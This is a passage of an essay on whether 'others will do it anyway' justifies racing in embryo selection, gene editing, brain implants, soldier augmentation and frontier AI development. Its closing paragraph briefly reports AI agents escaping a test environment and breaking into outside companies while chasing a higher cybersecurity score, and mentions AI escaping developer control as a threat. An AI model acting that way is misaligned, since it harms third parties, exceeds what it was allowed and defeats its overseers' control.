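The largest figure comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that they simulated ten million couples and assumed that predicted IQ had a standard deviation of 7.5 among a couple's embryos. That would require a score that captures half of the variation between siblings, and no existing score comes close. The figure is best read as an estimate of what selection might do once we understand the genetics almost completely.

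Karavani and colleagues (Cell, 2019) estimated that using existing genetic scores to choose among embryos would produce an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. They also studied real families with many adult children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, made much larger claims in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), it advertised a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the top and bottom embryos in a batch of ten, which puts the top embryo about 7 points above the average one. Nucleus says its score accounts for 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. That makes r about 0.44, and the formula then also gives a gain of 7 points. The advertised gap is therefore consistent with the 19% figure, but the figure itself is less certain.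 Nucleus adjusted it upwards to allow for an unreliable test, and the test measured only verbal and numerical reasoning. All the siblings had European ancestry.

Independent writers disagree about whether a gain of 7 points is possible. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at about 6 points from ten embryos, even with the best predictor this kind of study could produce. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an older analysis, puts it at 9. The 9-point estimate starts from how much of the variation in intelligence scores common genetic variants can explain. If part of that reflects family circumstances, as Live Science describes, the lower limit is more believable.

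American professional bodies have been sceptical too. According to Freedom Bunker, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from models rather than children.

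A gain of 5 points can still matter at the extremes. In a population with a mean IQ of 100, about 1.3 people in a thousand score above 145, and if the mean were 105, about 3.8 would. Live Science quotes Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, as saying he thought people would be interested in a test that made their child three times as likely to get into MIT. A 5-point gain would roughly triple a child's chance of admission if admission depended only on having an IQ above 145, though nearly all the selected children would still score below that.

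### Why a national race would be slow

Bostrom expected competition to spread embryo selection. In his 2014 book, he suggested that some countries, perhaps China or Singapore, might promote it while others objected on moral grounds. Once results began to show, the countries that held out would fear falling behind in science, business and war, and parents would see selected children filling the elite schools. He thought attitudes might change in as little as a decade. Willy and Faria (2025), in *Techno-natalism*, give another reason for governments to take an interest. Population is a source of national power, and as birth rates fall, more countries are promoting IVF, which embryo selection requires.

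Embryo selection is a slow way to win such a race because the children take decades to become scientists. Suppose country A begins in 2030 and selects every baby from ten embryos, for a gain of 5 IQ points each, and country B does the same from 2035. People work from age 25 to 65. In 2065, a quarter of A's workers will have been selected, which raises the average by 1.25 points, while B's average will be up by about 0.6. A therefore leads by only about 0.6 points after 35 years of conceiving every baby by IVF. If only a tenth of parents took part, the lead would be a tenth as large.

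Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. If only about one birth in 400 involved selection, they expected a negligible social effect over a generation.

The delay also makes it easier for a rival to respond. Country B can see A's clinics open long before any selected child finishes school, and it can start at once, since much of the genetic research is public. A country that waits for proof is worse off, because its own selected children will still need years to grow up. A cautious government might therefore prepare the clinics and the research without using them, much as Sweden kept open the option of building nuclear weapons. The situation that frightened Leo Szilard in 1939 was different, because a lead of a year or two in building an atomic bomb might have decided a war.

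Iterated embryo selection, a more powerful technique, could make the gap between countries much larger. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations, with each cycle taking months instead of a generation. Nobody can yet start a pregnancy with human eggs or sperm made this way, and the typical forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first such birth by 2033. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the children would be less closely related to their parents, which might put people off. Any advantage would also be delayed until the children grew up.

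### Smarter people before smarter machines

Some people want cognitive enhancement early because smarter people might handle the arrival of AI better, rather than to beat a rival. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that smarter people would speed up nearly all technical work, including work on machine intelligence and on the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence from harming the people who made it. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner, so the case for enhancement depends on which kind of work speeds up more.

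Bostrom saw reasons to think that greater intelligence would help more with the control problem than with building AI. Engineers can improve AI by trial and error, but they may get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, so they have to work out the answer in advance. Foresight probably depends more on intelligence than trial and error does. A more capable society might also be quicker to see that it needs precautions. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, persist for as long as the world stays as it is. Bostrom called these state risks, and faster progress towards a safer world shortens people's exposure to them.

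The danger from AI, however, is what Bostrom called a step risk, which people face once, during the transition. Their chances depend on how well they have prepared. Enhancement could bring the transition forward, but it would not speed up everything that preparation requires, such as building trust between governments. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the book, says Bostrom judged the state risks to be low compared with the step risk from AI. That makes the argument for shortening exposure to state risks much weaker. The notes add that anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a separate reason to favour speed, since advanced technology might save them from dying.

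Timing is a bigger obstacle to embryo selection than any of these arguments. A child selected in 2026 will not be doing research until about 2050, so selection can help with AI only if advanced AI is that far off or people deliberately delay it.

### The scare over BGI

In 2013 the American psychologist Geoffrey Miller warned in an essay for the website Edge that China might use embryo selection to raise intelligence by 5 to 15 IQ points each generation. He thought Western countries would be unable to compete after a couple of generations. His interview with Vice magazine spread the idea that China was already engineering geniuses. His evidence was a project at BGI, a Shenzhen company that was one of the world's largest DNA sequencers.

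The BGI project searched for genes linked to intelligence. It collected DNA from about 2,000 people with very high measured ability, many of them Americans, to compare with DNA from the general population. Western scientists took part, including Hsu, who denied that anyone was breeding geniuses. The project's sample was much too small. A 2018 study used data from 1.1 million people to find about 1,300 variants linked to how long people stay in education, and Nucleus trained its score on data from about 500,000.

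The project produced no embryo test, and no Chinese programme to select for intelligence is known to have followed. Miller's upper figure was unrealistic, because a gain of 15 points from ten embryos would need an r of 0.92. He had inferred that a programme existed from what a rival might be able to do, as Arthur Compton did in 1942. The mistake did little harm. No Western government began a crash programme in response, perhaps because nobody could claim that a cohort of Chinese babies would be dangerous within a few years.

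The first companies to sell such scores were American. In 2018 Genomic Prediction said it would flag embryos likely to have very low intelligence but would not pick out the brightest. Hsu told New Scientist that people would demand selection for high intelligence, and that another company would provide it if his did not. This is the replacement argument, and he was right. By 2025 Nucleus and Herasight were both scoring embryos for intelligence. Genomic Prediction's refusal can explain only part of the delay of about seven years, since the scores of 2018 were too weak to be much use. As far as anyone can tell, the company lost only sales by letting others go first.

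### He Jiankui and the rules that followed

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among existing embryos. If scientists edit an embryo early enough, the person who grows from it can pass the changes on, so biologists call this germline editing. Editing is currently a poor way to raise intelligence because each known variant has a tiny effect, and scientists would have to change hundreds of them safely.

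In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a cheap and accurate method introduced in 2012. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Experiments on mice had linked the gene to memory, but he told a conference that he opposed editing for enhancement.

China at first celebrated the achievement, according to *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024). After an international outcry, a court sentenced He Jiankui in 2019 to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such work since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases, and its 2024 guidelines ruled out any clinical use of germline editing.

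China jailed He Jiankui, the scientist who had put it ahead in editing babies, which it would hardly have done if it thought it was in a race. Its rules still allow laboratory research, so China has kept some of the knowledge without using it to create babies. No other scientist immediately followed him. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead.

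The American ban is less direct. Every year since 2015, Congress has used a clause in a spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would use embryos with heritable changes. Because such a trial needs the agency's permission, nobody can lawfully start one. The ban lapses if Congress fails to renew it. Scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money.

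Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to produce smarter, stronger people. It names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as companies that were considering embryo editing that year. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the company tests its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos in New York. Tie says she wants to prevent inherited diseases such as Huntington's.

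### Do bans move the work elsewhere?

If strict countries only push research into lax ones, their restraint changes little except where the work happens. Some research has moved this way. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt cite American scientists who moved embryo research to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law. When South Korea tightened its rules after a cloning scandal in 2005, some of its researchers moved their laboratories to the United States, China and Qatar. Preventive, which has raised $30 million, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder says it plans no pregnancies at present and will publish its safety results before considering any trials, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovenian parenting site Bibaleze.

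O'Brien-Udry and Pratt used published papers to trace the jobs of more than 100,000 researchers in genetic engineering, and scored 39 countries on how strict their gene-editing rules were. After CRISPR arrived in 2012, strict countries became slightly less attractive to these researchers. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt estimate that Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 scientists this way between 2012 and 2019. Strict countries also registered fewer patents. They may have registered fewer clinical trials too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

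Even that may overstate how much scientists moved. When O'Brien-Udry and Pratt allow for differences such as wealth and research spending, their figures show scientists drifting very slightly towards stricter countries before 2012, and the later shift roughly cancels this out. Genetic engineering also includes crops and treatments for adults, so most of the scientists in the data never worked on embryos. The study is therefore weak evidence about the few who want to edit babies, and it would take only one determined person to do it.

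O'Brien-Udry and Pratt also found evidence against the replacement argument. In 2020 they showed some of 1,075 Americans an invented news story about gene-edited babies, set in the United States, Britain or China. Reading about a scandal abroad made people less willing to fund gene-editing research at home, by about as much as reading about an American one, whereas in an arms race a rival's advance makes the other side hurry. But the participants did not become keener on strict regulation, possibly because most already wanted it.

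Embryos' genetic data is much easier to move across borders than a laboratory is. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions, and the regulator does not let them select by IQ. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that some British patients were using data-protection law to get their embryos' genetic data from clinics, then sending it to Herasight in the United States for ranking. The ban stops British clinics from offering this ranking, but it can't easily stop parents from knowing the scores when they say which embryo they prefer. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asked where Britain should draw the line between information and selection, since technology now reveals more about embryos than is clinically useful.

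Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* describes a debate in June 2026 in which speakers complained that Britain's fertility regulator had little power over unproven extras sold to patients. Britain cannot regulate a company in America, so closing this gap would probably require rules on what clinics do after parents have seen a score.

### Objections and replies

In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) worries that parents will expect too much, treat children as products and stigmatise people who lack the traits they chose. He wants policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that appear in adulthood. Supporters can answer that parents already try to give their children advantages, and that one embryo has to be chosen somehow. Neither point addresses false expectations, which a company encourages whenever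 it advertises the gap between the best and worst embryos.

Others object that this is eugenics, which tries to improve a population by controlling who is born. The usual reply is that parents now decide, whereas governments used to sterilise people by force. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is unconvinced, and argues in *A not so new eugenics* that judging only by consequences leads straightforwardly to a case for enhancement. If so, it is hard to see why parents who choose badly should keep the choice. A race between nations would make this problem worse, because a government afraid of falling behind has a reason to press its citizens to take part.

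Inequality is the objection closest to the replacement argument. Live Science warns of a "genetic arms race" in which richer families add a biological advantage to the ones they already have. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published the reply that regulators should make screening widely available. Even free screening would work less well for families without European ancestry until researchers have better data, and it would not stop parents from competing. If parents screen mainly to win their child a place at a selective university, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since the number of places stays the same however many parents screen. Shulman and Bostrom would answer that intelligence also contributes to science and the economy, so everyone gains something when other people's children are cleverer. Parents who decline screening may give up only a competitive advantage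 or something of real value, depending on how much of the benefit is shared in this way.

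## Brain implants and soldier enhancement

A brain implant that made adults more intelligent, one of Vinge's four routes, would work almost at once, while embryo selection would take decades to have an effect. Since 2020, defence officials and analysts in several countries have argued that their countries must study such implants, along with drugs and other ways to improve soldiers, because others will. As of 2026, brain implants are medical devices that help paralysed people use a computer or pick things up.

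### What the implants do

A brain-computer interface measures the brain's electrical activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Electrodes on the scalp can measure this activity without surgery, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), but the skull blurs the signal. Surgeons can get a clearer signal by placing electrodes over or inside the motor cortex, which controls movement. When a paralysed person imagines moving a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire in recognisable patterns. Software learns these patterns and moves a cursor or a robotic hand to match.

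Other devices send signals into the nervous system. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve, and Elon Musk's Neuralink is working on an implant to restore sight. *Minds at War* (2020), by the China analyst Elsa Kania, describes an experiment at Zhejiang University in which a person wearing a brain-computer interface steered a rat through a maze using electrodes implanted in its brain. An implant that only records brain activity gives its user another way to control a computer, but the user still receives the computer's output through the eyes and ears.

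Two implants have received most of the attention:

| | Neuralink (United States) | NEO (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | On 64 threads inside the brain | Eight, on the membrane around the brain |
| People implanted | 21 by January 2026, later 26 | 32 in the trial |
| What users control | Cursors, phones and robotic arms | An assistive robotic hand |
| Status in 2026 | In trials | Approved for sale in China |

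The figure of 26 patients comes from a blog post by a vendor, Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, which says Neuralink reached that number about two and a half years after the trials began in January 2024. Seven patients had operations at a London hospital in late 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Musk had promised high-volume production in 2026. The head of a competitor told The Debrief that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands.

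Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits per second is like picking the right square out of about a thousand, once a second. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), from the enthusiast site Tesla North, which repeats company figures, puts ordinary mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second and reports that several Neuralink participants have beaten that range, one of them in his first week. This is a great gain for someone who cannot move their hands, but a healthy person would undergo brain surgery for roughly the control a mouse already provides.

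An implant's performance can also get worse. According to an unsigned article on the website Live in the Future, some of the implant's threads pulled out of the brain of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in the weeks after surgery, and his rate fell from 8 bits per second to as low as 3.

Neither company's trials tested whether an implant makes anyone more intelligent. Neuralink's participants have paralysis or severe speech impairment, and NEO's have spinal cord injuries in the neck. The reported results concern cursor control and hand movement, not memory or reasoning. These results are not evidence that the implants improve a healthy person's thinking, and they cannot rule out that a later device might.

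### Who is ahead

On 13 March 2026, China's regulator approved NEO, the first invasive brain-computer interface for movement that any country had cleared for routine use, according to Platt's *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (2026). China's health insurance agency gave it a billing code within 48 hours. WIRED's *China Approves the First Brain Chips for Sale* (2026) reports that the 32 people in the trial had no adverse side effects over 18 months. The developer told China Daily that it expected to treat its first patient outside the trials during 2026 (*Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod*, 2026).

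Brain implants for paralysis were still experimental in the United States in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) described two Neuralink studies planned for eight patients in total. The Food and Drug Administration has given the company's speech and vision projects "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the agency's review but does not allow sales.

In *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*, Paradromics, an American competitor to China's implant companies, disputes headlines saying that China has pulled ahead. Paradromics has a commercial reason to play down a rival, but the design of the devices partly supports its view. Isaacs-Thomas (2026) explains in *ICYMI* that the electrodes of NEO, the Chinese implant, don't enter the brain. This makes the device less risky to implant, but it picks up less detail than electrodes among the neurons do. China was first to approve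 an implant partly because its companies had a simpler one to submit. It leads in bringing a product to market, but that doesn't mean it has the most capable implant.

### France, Britain and Germany

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) advised the French armed forces ministry to allow research on augmentation but strictly limit its use. It covered anything that "crosses the body barrier", from vaccines and stimulants to implants. The committee wanted to prohibit genetic enhancement, cognitive changes that would affect a soldier's free will when firing, and any augmentation whose side effects nobody had studied. But it wrote that research "must not be inhibited", in case French forces fell behind.

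The committee's evidence about rivals was weak. It cited a 2017 strategic review, which warned that some governments were stepping up work on very advanced technology and might leave Europe behind. The warning named no country and was not specifically about augmentation. The committee also feared that France might lose status compared with its allies. A brief from the French military research institute IRSEM (2021) names one power, the United States, as an example, so France was trying to keep up with an ally as well as possible enemies.

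When the ministry published the opinion in December 2020, the defence minister, Florence Parly, said that invasive augmentation was not part of current plans. According to CNN (2020), she added that "not everyone has the same scruples as us" and that France had to prepare for such a future. Her position resembles that of a player in a stag hunt. It also allows for France to study augmentation to understand a threat without putting implants in its own soldiers, two decisions that the replacement argument tends to merge.

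The following May, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with the German armed forces' planning office, went further and warned that countries might have to use augmentation "or risk surrendering influence, prosperity and security to those who will." The study looks ahead to 2050 and is not official policy. In its foreword, two generals claim that potential adversaries are already developing augmentation and will not observe the same ethical and legal limits, but they name no programme or source there. Britain's Strategic Command (2021) compared augmentation to cyber warfare in a blog post and said that being left behind could be even more dangerous.

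The planners' own findings make the matter look less urgent. They rated implanted and external brain interfaces as technologically immature. They thought armies could make large gains at low cost from better sleep and nutrition, and no rival could prevent this. They also accepted that a country might be able to protect itself against an augmented enemy without augmenting its own side, much as the United States could prepare for Soviet germ weapons with vaccines and detectors rather than germ weapons of its own. They warned that augmentation could lead to a new arms race if governments did not begin talking early.

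### Ratcliffe's claim and the Belfer report

John Ratcliffe, then the American director of national intelligence, made a more specific accusation in The Wall Street Journal on 3 December 2020, writing that China had run tests on its own soldiers "in hope of developing soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities." Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering ‘Super Soldiers’?* (2021) notes that he offered no evidence. China called his allegations a "miscellany of lies." Snopes asked the next administration whether it stood by the claim but had received no answer by the time of publication.

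Ratcliffe did not say what kind of enhancement he meant. His sentence mentions neither genes nor implants and would cover a test of pills to keep soldiers awake. France has had rules for the military use of such drugs since 2015, so a similar sentence might well be true of France. The claim became more alarming when others repeated it. Futurism's *US Official Claims China Is Testing Biologically Enhanced Supersoldiers* said Ratcliffe had accused China of using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but the sentence it quotes from him does not mention CRISPR. Ratcliffe may have had good secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot judge it, just as congressmen in 1960 could not check the Air Force's count of Soviet missiles.

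*Augmentation Nation*, a 2025 policy brief by Davis, Dajee and Bhayana from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the fullest recent version of the argument. They want the United States to treat augmentation as a field of defence as important as cyber warfare or space, writing that "delay is decline." They think China and Russia are gaining because they have centralised programmes and looser ethical limits, while American work is scattered among agencies.

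Davis and colleagues offer stronger evidence of China's ambitions than of its capabilities. China's military has written augmentation into its plans for future war, and its research institutes are "reportedly" pursuing gene editing, brain-computer interfaces and EEG monitoring of soldiers. But Davis and colleagues describe enhanced Chinese units only as a possibility, and they accept that the United States still leads in basic research. They cite the gene-edited babies of 2018 as a sign of China's readiness to push limits, although China imprisoned the scientist responsible. They expect no breakthroughs from Russia because its economy and science are too weak, and they suggest that President Putin's remarks about genetic super-soldiers may mean he would prefer international rules.

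The brief is also inconsistent about whether scruples are a handicap. It warns of "ethical overmatch", in which a rival wins because it is willing to do things Americans won't. Yet it also recommends treating transparency, reversibility and consent as a strategic advantage. The second view has some merit, since an army that skips safety tests may disable its own soldiers.

### China's reasons

Kania's evidence is stronger because she names researchers and quotes Chinese military writers. She found that a team at China's National University of Defense Technology had worked on brain-computer interfaces for more than 20 years. Its volunteers could use EEG signals to operate a robot or drive a vehicle. Another military laboratory was putting implants in macaque monkeys. A local plan in Tianjin called for research on brain-controlled unmanned systems and automatic sniper rifles. One military researcher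 imagined networks of linked brains that would let commanders and their units share information directly, though he admitted the technology was far from mature. Kania doubted whether some of these ideas were feasible.

Some of this interest was a response to the United States. According to Kania, the American brain research programme led China to begin planning its own national brain project, which runs from 2016 to 2030. She also reports that the Chinese military was worried about the biology office of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In an email quoted in Defense One's *Defense Intel Chief Worried About Chinese ‘Integration of Human and Machines’*, she wrote that Chinese military experts seemed concerned with "keeping pace" with American work on military uses of neuroscience.

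American research cannot explain all of China's work on brain science. The American programme dates from 2013, but *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) reports that China made brain science a research priority in 2006, and traces Chinese efforts to combine neuroscience with artificial intelligence back to at least 1999. China's 2017 plan for AI also aimed for a first-mover advantage, a motive that did not depend on what anyone else was doing. The American programme probably affected the size and timing of China's brain project more than whether China studied the brain.

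China's plans since 2025 have been more visibly commercial. According to WIRED's headline, the country has a plan to dominate the industry. NEO got its billing code quickly, which suggests that the regulator and the insurance agency were working together. Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* also treats the approval as a sign that China intends to compete. A medical device that moves a robotic hand is not evidence of a programme to enhance soldiers, but China has a policy of sharing civilian advances with its military, so foreign planners are unlikely to see civilian and military work as separate.

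### Each side as the other's reason

The Defense One article shows the United States and China each reacting to the other's work on merging humans with machines. Robert Ashley, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told an army conference that he was increasingly worried about the Chinese work. Kania explains in the same article that China was partly trying to catch up with the Americans. Chinese officers could cite the agency's concern as proof that the Americans took the field seriously, and Davis and colleagues later cited Chinese ambitions as a reason for the United States to spend more.

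This can happen without anyone lying, because each government can see the other's budgets and scientific papers but cannot easily tell what the work is for. The equipment that lets a patient move a cursor might one day let a pilot control a drone. Argentina and Brazil had the same difficulty with their secret enrichment plants and solved it by inspecting each other. Inspecting brain implant research would be harder, because it takes place in many hospitals and universities as well as military laboratories.

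Both sides also talk as if they had little choice. The British and German planners called augmentation "inevitable" because the technology already existed. Kania found Chinese officers citing Friedrich Engels's claim that military technology changes warfare almost necessarily, often against the commander's will. Allan Dafoe's theory of military competition supports this view when a technology gives a real advantage over a rival. Nobody has yet shown that brain implants give such an advantage, and governments are reacting to each other's expectations.

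### What holding back has changed so far

If one company held back from building medical brain implants, others would clearly build them. American and Chinese companies were testing them at the same time, and several others are competing with them. If Neuralink had never existed, paralysed people would still have had implants to try, though perhaps later. No one, however, has yet built an implant that makes healthy people more intelligent.

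France is not known to have suffered militarily from refusing invasive augmentation. Five years after Parly spoke, the Belfer brief still described enhanced enemy units as a possibility. Five years is a short time to judge a technology that develops slowly, and states may be running secret programmes, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But an army that rushed to give its soldiers implants in 2020 would have used less capable devices than those available now.

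Research on monkeys is a clearer example of restraint moving work elsewhere. The United States and Europe cut back on primate research because of cost and ethical objections, while China expanded it. Hannas and Chang describe China using cheap laboratory monkeys to attract foreign scientists whose own countries restricted their work. Nikos Logothetis, a director at a Max Planck institute in Germany, announced plans to help run a $106 million primate centre in Shanghai. Western limits did not stop this work, and some Western expertise moved to China with it. The limits did spare some animals in Western laboratories, which was part of their purpose.

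It is also fairly clear that, in general, one side's work sped up the other's, though nobody has measured the effect. The American programme gave China a reason to fund its own, and Hannas and Chang describe a large Chinese effort to acquire foreign technology by legal and illegal means. They think weakness in theory is a small handicap for China, since scientists publish theory openly. More American spending would therefore probably help China as well as the United States, at least where the results are public.

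So far, companies that came second have lost some prestige and perhaps some sales. The larger fear is of an enemy whose commanders think or react faster. Nobody has demonstrated a device that would give them this advantage, so the harm from falling behind such an enemy can't yet be estimated.

### Consent, reversibility and advantages that cancel out

Soldiers have a legal duty to obey orders, so they may be less free than patients to refuse an implant. The French committee wanted consent to be the rule but allowed for justified exceptions, which the authorities would define in advance. French soldiers already have to accept certain vaccinations. The committee also worried about "implicit coercion", in which soldiers feel pressure from their team or superiors to accept an augmentation. Because augmented soldiers might see the others as a hindrance, it recommended that soldiers doing the same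 job in a unit generally receive the same augmentation. That avoids creating two classes of soldier, but it makes refusing harder because anyone who refuses holds back the whole unit.

Competition makes this problem worse. If commanders believe that enemy soldiers have implants, they can present any soldier's refusal to get one as a danger to everyone else. The replacement argument then puts pressure on soldiers who never agreed to take part in a race.

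The committee also asked the armed forces always to seek reversible augmentations. It imagined a soldier whose artificial arm was a weapon he could not take off, and another who could not bear to live without an augmentation after leaving the army. Removing an implant requires another operation. An enemy could also attack the implant, since researchers have already found security weaknesses in pacemakers and insulin pumps.

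Armies may also find augmentation hard to reverse. The British and German planners expected it to change how forces are organised, what they buy and how they fight. A government that waits can still adopt implants later, but it cannot easily go back once it has rebuilt its forces around them. Henry Smyth made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb, and the point is stronger for implants because no rival is close to a decisive device.

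Many military advantages also disappear once both sides have them. If an implant helps one army's pilots react faster, they may win more fights. Once the other army gets the same implant, neither side is better off, and both have to live with the surgery and its side effects. Armies have been through something like this with drugs. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes that soldiers have long used amphetamines and opioids for an edge. Implants that companies sell openly would spread even faster, because a rival could buy them.

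This objection doesn't apply to every benefit. The French committee thought that augmentation might reduce trauma and help soldiers judge how much force to use. Those benefits would be worth having even if the enemy gained them too, and so would real gains in intelligence, which would be useful outside war. But these would be reasons to develop the technology even if no rival existed. The case for hurrying depends on the benefits that a rival can cancel by catching up.

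## AI companies that held back

Brain implants have yet to give anyone a competitive advantage, but AI companies have several times delayed products that already worked. Their announcements and their rivals' releases are dated, so it is fairly easy to tell how soon someone else built the same thing. It is harder to tell how much a company lost by waiting, because companies seldom disclose the loss of customers or staff.

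### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November.

In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were the first to release a model of the same size. They built it from OpenAI's published description and estimated that training it cost about $50,000. OpenAI's restraint had delayed the release of such a model by about six months. Its example helped persuade only one rival to hold back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would release his own copy on 1 July, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

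Those six months seem to have mattered little. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it wasn't selling the model, so it had few sales to lose. When a copy costs $50,000 and the instructions are public, the probability that someone else will build the model is close to 1.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research because it did not want to speed up AI development. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

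Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders rushed out ChatGPT partly because they heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's restraint did not reassure OpenAI, which saw only that a competitor had a product on the way. Khrushchev made a similar mistake with his missiles, although he actively hid how few he had.

ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot, but Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses that built its models into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Anthropic may have lost much of the consumer market by coming second, but it remained a competitor.

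### The argument in company rules

By 2025 the replacement argument was part of OpenAI's written policy. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards a model then needs. The April 2025 version says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

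Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, paraphrases the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." This leaves out the rule's conditions, but those conditions don't answer her main objection, which is that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the rules whenever it likes. She wants someone independent to set limits for all of them.

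OpenAI's reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. A criminal who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from a second model. But if a model might escape its developer's control, every careless developer adds another chance of disaster, so a rival's recklessness doesn't justify taking fewer precautions.

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more powerful than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone, and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," Anthropic wrote in the policy, as quoted by Futurism. It also thought that a company that stopped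 would soon be doing safety research on outdated models.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, replied that the companies had helped create the race they now gave as their excuse. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law (the interview is summarised in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). Anthropic objects only to pausing alone, so a law would have answered its objection, though Congress might not have passed one.

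The new condition also limits what the policy can achieve. At most one company can have a significant lead at a time, so even if every developer adopted the rule, it would never require more than one of them to pause at once. The rule would stop applying to that company once a rival caught up, which is when a race is most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system to slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back that year without an agreement.

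| What the company held back | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public release of Mythos Preview (April) | Nine weeks, until it released Fable 5, a model of the same class | OpenAI had Astra, also extremely good at hacking, by August |
| OpenAI: part of its training (August) | Two weeks for some training, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
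| Anthropic: its riskier training environments (reported on 31 August) | Several weeks | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | At most about seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Google released four Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic: training of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Google and OpenAI had just released new models |

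Accidents prompted much of this restraint. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the training environments it considered riskier.

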